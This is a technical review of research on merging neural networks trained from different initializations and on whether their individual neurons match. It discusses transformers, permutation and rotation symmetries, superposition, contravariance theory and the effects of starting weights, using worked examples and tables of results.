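In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, Verma and Elbayad (2024) merged pairs of BERT models, which are transformers that learn to fill in missing words. They used five models trained with different starting weights and data orders, and averaged the results over all ten pairs.

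They aligned MLP neurons by their activations, as in other networks. Attention heads needed two steps, because dimensions can't move from one head to another without changing the model. They first found the best pairing of dimensions for every pair of heads, then the best pairing of heads.

Aligning both parts reduced the merged model's perplexity almost sevenfold compared with plain averaging. But the barrier was still 3.71, which makes perplexity about 40 times as high as the original models' if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Alignment raised the average correlation between paired neurons, but no layer's average exceeded 0.3. This isn't far below the 0.4 that Jordan and colleagues report for image classifiers, so correlation alone doesn't determine whether a merger works.

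The residual stream was even harder to merge. All the layers share it, so the same permutation has to work for every layer. Permutations chosen by correlating activations gave barriers of 7.3 to 7.6, compared with 4.95 when Verma and Elbayad left the coordinates in their original order. The models started from independent random weights, so keeping the original order amounts to pairing coordinates at random, and matching by correlation did worse than that. The reason is unclear, but the result fits de Varda and colleagues' finding that residual-stream coordinates match only slightly better than random mixtures do.

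Permutations may also be too restrictive for these parts of a transformer. An attention head compares a query W_Q x with a key W_K y by multiplying matching entries and adding them up. If we rotate both by the same matrix R, the result is unchanged:

(R W_Q x)ᵀ(R W_K y) = (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y)

Two heads could therefore compute the same function in rotated coordinates, and no permutation would align them. (Models with rotary position encoding allow fewer such rotations.) *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) examines how rotations can be used in merging, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also looks for connections between transformers. In June 2026, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* proposed a method for much larger models, and said that whether they can be connected was still largely unexplored.

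If two transformers can be merged after rotations, their attention heads and residual streams carry similar information, but their individual coordinates need not match. MLP neurons are a better test of whether networks learn the same neurons, because the nonlinearity rules out most rotations and leaves reordering as the main way to align them.

### Narrow networks

Narrow networks are usually harder to merge. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* found permutations that removed the barrier between wide fully connected networks, but not between narrower ones. It suggests that the narrow networks may be genuinely different, but acknowledges that better permutations might exist. Ainsworth and colleagues also say that their search may have missed good permutations for narrow networks, or that some symmetry other than reordering may relate these networks.

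Failing to find a good permutation is only weak evidence that none exists. For VGG and ResNet, the search used by Entezari and colleagues also failed on reordered copies of a single network, where a perfect permutation existed. Weight matching is a better search method, but it too can miss the best permutation.

Making networks wider doesn't always make them easier to merge. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate another network. As width increased, the barrier that remained after reordering the neurons fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent.

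### Does a successful merger show that neurons match?

A natural explanation for a low barrier is that reordering made the two sets of weights nearly equal. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, tested this and found that it was wrong. Weight matching brought the networks only slightly closer together:

| Network | Data | Reduction in distance between weights | Barrier after matching |
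|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 0.04 |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 0.17 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | −0.18 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 20.3% | −0.03 |

(A negative barrier means that the merged network had a lower loss than the originals.) If the two networks' weights were unrelated and equal in total size before matching, a 7% reduction corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.13 between them afterwards, and even the 20% reduction corresponds to about 0.36.

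Ito and colleagues found that the permutations mainly aligned the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly. These directions influence a layer's output the most. Each can involve many neurons, so two networks could share these directions while most of their individual neurons differed. The straight-through estimator also finds permutations with low barriers, but it didn't align even these directions.

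Neurons in wide layers can also match closely by chance. Suppose two untrained networks each have 500 neurons that read a two-dimensional input, and each neuron's incoming weights have length 1 and point in a random direction. We can pair the neurons so that most partners are within about 10 degrees of each other, a cosine of at least 0.98. They match because many neurons share a small space, and they would match equally well if we rotated all of one network's weight vectors.

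Entezari and colleagues prove a result of this kind for untrained networks with one hidden layer of h neurons and d inputs. Some permutation makes the averaged network's output differ from the average of the two outputs by at most about h^(−1/(2d+4)). This bound shrinks very slowly as h grows. Halving it takes 256 times as many neurons with two inputs, and about 10^473 times as many with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain mergers of realistic networks. Ainsworth and colleagues also found barrier-free permutations only later in training, so training must contribute. It could make the networks learn the same neurons, or it could concentrate their weights in fewer directions, which would make neurons more likely to match by chance.

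The clearest evidence against the inference comes from Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*. They merged very wide networks without matching any neurons. The table gives the loss of accuracy at the midpoint, in percentage points:

| Network | Data | Width multiplier | Neurons left in place | Neurons reordered by weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 16 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
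| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Accuracy also stayed high when one network's neurons were shuffled at random before averaging. The loss barrier was also close to zero after the merged network's output scores were multiplied by a suitable constant.

For example, suppose networks A and B from the first example have four neurons each. A computes x with neurons 1 and 2, B computes x with neurons 3 and 4, and all the other weights are zero. In the averaged network, each neuron has half its original incoming and outgoing weights, so each pair contributes x/4 and the output is x/2. Doubling the output gives x. The merger works because the networks use different neurons and don't interfere with each other.

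Ito and colleagues found approximately this arrangement in their wide networks. Most neurons were nearly inactive, the active ones overlapped less as width increased, and each network's weights produced almost no output from the other's activations. The merged network therefore behaved like an ensemble that averages the two original networks' outputs. This result depended on strong weight decay, which tends to make networks use few directions. With a weight decay of 0.0001 instead of 0.003, large barriers returned.

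Permutations can still matter. Plain averaging failed badly in Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments and for Singh and Jaggi's networks of ordinary width, so the pairing must have captured something real about the neurons there. That could still be a shared space with partly arbitrary axes rather than a set of matching neurons. Comparing the correlations with a rotated baseline would help to distinguish these possibilities, but neither Jordan and colleagues nor Verma and Elbayad did so.

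Merging three networks, A, B and C, is a stricter test than merging two. If they had the same neurons, the permutations that align B and C with A would also align B with C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that earlier evidence supported only the weaker claim that two networks can be aligned by a permutation, which may differ for each pair. In its experiments, the barriers among three networks fell as the networks got wider, which it presents as the first evidence that one permutation per network might be enough under some conditions.

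## Why some neurons recur and most do not

Two networks can represent exactly the same features without having any matching neurons. Suppose four independent features of equal variance, f₁ to f₄, have to share two neurons. Network A pairs them one way and network B another:

| Correlation | B1 = (f₁ + f₃)/√2 | B2 = (f₂ + f₄)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A2 = (f₃ + f₄)/√2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

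Each neuron in A shares one of its two features with each neuron in B, so every such pair has a correlation of 0.5. The best linear prediction of A1 from B's neurons has a correlation of 0.71 with A1, which leaves half the variance unexplained. If B were only a rotated copy of A, a linear map would predict A1 exactly.

This example is too small to be realistic, because f₁ and f₂ can't be distinguished in network A. With more neurons, each feature can have its own pattern across several of them, and the patterns can be distinguished as long as few features are active at once. There are also many more ways to arrange the features. In a toy model with ten features and five neurons, Elhage and colleagues found that each feature occupied a pair of neurons when features were active at most 4% of the time. Five neurons form ten pairs, so there are 10! ways to assign one feature to each pair. The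 neurons can be reordered in 120 ways, so 10!/120 = 30,240 arrangements differ by more than the order of the neurons. These may not all be equally good, but there are enough of them that different training runs can easily end up with different mixtures.

### Separating the features

Longon and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained small networks to compress 64 features into a layer of 8, 16 or 32 neurons and then reconstruct them. Each feature was active on 10% of the examples, and errors on the most important feature counted about nine times as much as errors on the least important. They trained two networks of each size from different seeds.

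Because the features were known, Longon and colleagues could read from the weights how each neuron mixed the features that both networks represented. They compared these weights across the two networks, and for almost all neurons, the best match had a correlation below 0.5. The networks had learned many of the same features but mixed them differently in individual neurons.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network to separate its activations into a larger set of rarely active features. Matching these features instead of the neurons raised the soft matching score considerably for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, and the score approached 1. With 8 neurons, the score fell, probably because the two networks had kept different features. The seed can therefore affect both which features a narrow layer represents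 and how it mixes them, and either difference can prevent two layers from matching.

A larger, sparser set of activations might match better regardless of what it represents. To control for this, Longon and colleagues also matched the features of a trained autoencoder with those of an autoencoder that still had its random starting weights. The toy networks allowed a more direct check. At every size, the trained autoencoders' features correlated better with the true features than the neurons did.

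Longon and colleagues also tested real networks. They compared two ResNet50 classifiers trained on ImageNet from different seeds, and did the same with two vision transformers. In ResNet50, the autoencoders lowered the matching score in an intermediate layer but raised it in a deep one. In the transformers, they raised it in both layers tested, and more in the deeper one. Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers have more complex, rarer features, which are more likely to share neurons with other features.

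This is weaker evidence for superposition than the toy result, because nobody knows the true features of these networks. An autoencoder would also improve the match between two layers that represent the same features along rotated axes, even without superposition. This matters especially for the transformers, because the measurements came from the output of the MLP layer, where no nonlinearity is applied to each coordinate. The random control doesn't rule this out, nor does it show whether trained autoencoders would find matching features in two untrained networks that receive the same images.

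The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its own random seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of features had a match in an autoencoder trained from another seed when each autoencoder had 512 features, but only 55% did when each had 32,768. Some features can therefore fail to match even if the networks the autoencoders are trained on are identical.

### How a hard task could force neurons to match

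Superposition can explain why most neurons don't match. Contravariance is an explanation for why some do. The idea is that a harder task has fewer solutions, so networks that solve it should be more alike. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi turn this into theorems, which depend on three definitions:

- A ReLU neuron is "used" if its value before the ReLU crosses zero on the task's inputs and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight.
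- The hardness of a task for a given layer, m, is the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of that architecture can reach a chosen loss.
- A layer is "minimal" if none of its neurons are redundant. Duplicates are redundant, for example, and so are neurons whose nonlinear effects cancel.

The first theorem is the one about kinks from the discussion of VGG and ResNet. If two networks agree up to a linear map in two adjacent layers, every used neuron in the earlier layer must have a partner in the other network. If the task requires at least m neurons in that layer, and the used neurons all have distinct zero boundaries, then at least a fraction m/d of the layer's neurons must match, where d is the layer's width. For example, if the layer has 100 neurons and the task requires 60, at least 60% of the layer's neurons match.

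Partner neurons cross zero along the same boundary, so one neuron's value before the ReLU is a multiple of the other's. The multiple can be negative, in which case the two neurons are active on opposite sides of the boundary and a search for high positive correlations after the ReLU would miss the pair.

This theorem assumes that the layers already agree up to a linear map. A second one, which Yamins and Nayebi call the zippering theorem, explains where that agreement could come from. If the layers are minimal and two networks agree linearly at the last one, the neurons must match in the layer before it, then in the layer before that, and so on. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Training doesn't choose weights uniformly from that space, so it could favour the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would, but leave the question open.

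They also prove approximate versions, in which the guaranteed share of matching neurons shrinks as the linear agreement weakens. The rate depends on constants they have not calculated for any real architecture, so the theory doesn't yet give a number to compare with the 1–5% of neurons that match in GPT-2. For transformers, the theorems cover MLP neurons and attention heads but not the coordinates of the residual stream, which is consistent with how weakly those coordinates match.

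### Do real networks meet the conditions?

Yamins and Nayebi think m/d is often moderate or high in practice. They point out that the layers of image classifiers are narrow compared with the variety of images in ImageNet, and that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the extra neurons are useful. But nobody has measured m. To estimate it, they suggest pruning networks or retraining them at restricted widths. If a network with a layer half as wide reaches the same loss, m is at most d/2, and the theorem can guarantee partners for at most half of the original layer's neurons.

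Evidence suggests that many layers in language models are not minimal. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated, and GPT-2 medium has over a hundred neurons that respond to the beginning of a text.

The linear agreement is also far from exact. Yamins and Nayebi discuss an experiment in which AlexNet-like networks from different seeds were close to linearly equivalent before each nonlinearity but much less so after it. They take this drop as a sign that the networks use their nonlinearities. I think it also suggests that many neurons either have no partner in the other network or have one with the opposite sign. If every neuron had a partner that differed only by a positive scale factor, ReLU would preserve the agreement, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z).

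Theiss and colleagues object more generally that harder tasks need not narrow the set of solutions if models grow along with their tasks, because a network's freedom to change its internal representation without changing its function grows with width until it reaches a limit. But they also find that some features are essential. Under any of the symmetries they study, at least one neuron must represent each essential feature, up to scale and, for ReLU, sign. The remaining neurons are auxiliary and can differ freely.

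They also show that, under certain conditions, the freedom disappears if training selects the smallest weights that compute the function. The auxiliary features then vanish, and each essential feature contributes to the representation in proportion to its role in the output. Weight decay pushes networks toward these smallest weights but doesn't guarantee that they reach them.

The closest experimental test of contravariance used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* compared 3,400 of them on four tasks from neuroscience. According to Yamins and Nayebi's summary, harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar across seeds but their weights more different. The theory allows for this, since reordering neurons or adding redundant ones changes the weights without changing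 the computation. But the comparison doesn't show whether individual neurons matched. The experiment in which networks lost accuracy when trained to avoid another network's axes is also consistent with contravariance, but it didn't vary task difficulty.

### What the starting weights decide

If many sets of neurons solve a task equally well, training still ends up with one of them. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, work out which one in a simple case, where a network with one layer of ReLU neurons without biases learns a linear function of normally distributed inputs.

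Two neurons are enough for this task. To compute 2x₁, for example, a network can use

2 ReLU(x₁) − 2 ReLU(−x₁)

With only two neurons, both must point along the x₁ axis, in opposite directions. With four, the network can instead use

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

which also equals 2x₁, although none of its neurons point along that axis. The best correlation between a neuron in one solution and a neuron in the other is only 0.64. Both solutions have zero loss and a gradient of zero, so training would never move from one to the other.

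Tsikouras and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) nevertheless finds an aligned solution, with high probability, if the starting weights are small enough. At first the network's output is almost zero, so the neurons barely affect one another. The target pulls each neuron towards one of the two directions, depending on the sign of the neuron's outgoing weight. The neurons turn first and grow later. The aligned solutions also have the lowest total neuron strength, where a neuron's strength is the size of its outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weight vector, and SGD finds them without weight decay.

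What the starting weights do determine is how much of the function each neuron carries. For neuron j, let

G_j = (|a_j| + c_j)/2

where a_j is its initial outgoing weight and c_j is the component of its initial incoming weights along the direction it will end up in. Among neurons that end up pointing the same way, neuron j's final share of the total strength is approximately

G_j² / Σ_i G_i²

If two such neurons both start with |a| = 1, but one has c = 1 and the other has c = 0, then G is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, and their shares are 80% and 20%. The early difference persists because all the neurons grow at nearly the same rate.

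In 60 runs with 4, 16 or 64 neurons, every network aligned before it fitted the target. At each width, the predicted and actual shares correlated at 0.948 or higher on a logarithmic scale, and the typical error was at most about 9%.

A matching study would probably miss this dependence on the seed. Neurons that point in the same direction have activation vectors that differ only in scale, so their correlation is 1 however unequal their shares. Every neuron in one run would therefore have an almost perfect partner in the next, even when removing one of the pair would do far more damage than removing the other.

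The result also shows that training can align many more neurons than the contravariance theorem guarantees. The task needs two neurons, so the theorem could guarantee partners for at most two of the 64 in the layer, but all 64 aligned.

A linear target has only one direction to learn, though. When a network has to learn several features, its starting weights could also affect which neuron learns which feature. Shi and colleagues describe theoretical work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights put several features on the same neuron even though the layer had room for all of them. If 64 features each landed on one of 1,024 neurons at random, about two pairs would share a neuron, and a new seed would usually produce different pairs. With only 64 neurons, there would be about 32 such pairs. Chance sharing could therefore account for many mismatches between seeds when a layer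 has few neurons per feature, but few when the layer is very wide.

### Which neurons should recur?

The explanations are compatible, and all of them could be partly right. They differ in what they predict, and researchers have tested only some of the predictions:

| Prediction | Source | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separating mixed features improves matching | Superposition | Confirmed in toy networks with 16 and 32 neurons, and in three of four layers of real image networks |
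| Neurons for common, important features recur most | Superposition | Not tested directly across network seeds |
| Harder tasks make more neurons recur | Contravariance | Not tested for single neurons |
| Starting weights set each neuron's share of the function | Initialization | Confirmed for a linear target |
| As layers widen, the share of recurring neurons rises and then falls | Superposition | Toy models only, without matching across seeds |

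Universal neurons in GPT-2 have large weights and activate rarely but strongly. Superposition can account for the large weights. According to *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), a network should give its most important features their own neurons, make less important features share neurons, and ignore the rest. If a dedicated neuron does an important job, the benefit of large weights outweighs the penalty on them. Contravariance gives a looser prediction about weight size, because any neuron with nonzero outgoing weights counts as used. Nandan and colleagues damaged the model by removing universal neurons. This result fits both explanations, but it is weak evidence for either because the experiment had no matched control group.

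The low activation rate can be consistent with the idea that common features get their own neurons, because a neuron's activation rate depends on how many features it mixes as well as on how common they are. A neuron dedicated to one feature that appears on 0.5% of tokens is active on 0.5% of tokens. A neuron that mixes ten independent features, each on 0.2% of tokens, is active on about 2%. The dedicated neuron is active less often, although its feature is more common than any of the ten.

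Studies of toy models have found opposite effects of feature frequency on mixing. Elhage and colleagues found that neurons mixed more features as the features became rarer, while *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found more mixing as features became more frequent. The models were set up differently, so we can't predict from either result what will happen in a language model.

Sparse autoencoders provide an indirect test. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 of them on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream, changing only the autoencoder's seed. Stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, while unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5%, were active on 0.18%. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing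 four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to compensate for the difference in frequency. As a group, the unstable features occupied similar subspaces in different runs, so they were not pure noise. Common, important features therefore recurred more reliably in this experiment, but all the autoencoders described the same trained model, and nobody has shown the same for neurons in separately trained models.

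### Width and scale

Under superposition, a wider layer should have more neurons that each represent a single feature, because fewer features have to share a neuron. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* found this, but the fraction of single-feature neurons peaked when there was one neuron per feature. Beyond that point, extra neurons have no new features to represent. If single-feature neurons are the ones that recur across seeds, their number should keep growing with width, while their share of the layer should rise and then fall.

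Contravariance sets a minimum share of m/d, which falls as a layer gets wider if the task stays the same. A higher share would not contradict the theory. Tsikouras and colleagues found no loss of alignment as width increased from 4 to 64 neurons, so spare width doesn't always lead to different neurons.

The GPT-2 results don't show which of these accounts is right. The universal share was lower in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, but the larger model is deeper as well as wider. Some of the drop may also come from a higher rotated baseline in the larger model. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with CKA scores for whole layers. The best score expected by chance over all pairs of layers differs between models, and correcting for it turned a rising trend with size into a falling one in LLaMA-1 models. In GPT-2, the larger number of candidates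 can explain only a little of the drop. Searching 98,304 coordinates instead of 36,864 raises the expected best chance correlation by about 5%, for example from 0.30 to 0.31. Judging by how the share changes with the threshold in GPT-2 small, this would lower the universal share by about a tenth, but the actual share fell by more than two-thirds. The baseline could also rise for other reasons, such as activations that vary in fewer independent directions. Wide networks are often easier to merge, but this doesn't show which account is right either, because mergers can succeed without matching neurons.

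The amount and quality of training data may also matter. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, derive a formula for two-layer linear networks trained on separate noisy samples of the same task. With equal amounts of signal and noise, the directions that two networks learn have a correlation of 0.17 when there are half as many examples as input dimensions. The correlation falls to 0 when there are as many examples as dimensions, then rises to 0.5 with twice as many and 0.91 with eleven times as many. Nonlinear networks showed a similar dip and recovery. This suggests that features with a clear signal in plenty of data should be the most reproducible. However, Umar and Laio compared which inputs each network places close together, not single neurons.

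A cleaner test of width would be to train transformers that differ only in the number of neurons per MLP layer, with several seeds at each width, and measure both the number and the share of universal neurons. If the share rose with width at first, that would favour superposition, because spare capacity alone would not explain the rise. If the share only fell, the result would be harder to interpret, because even the narrowest layers might already have had spare neurons.
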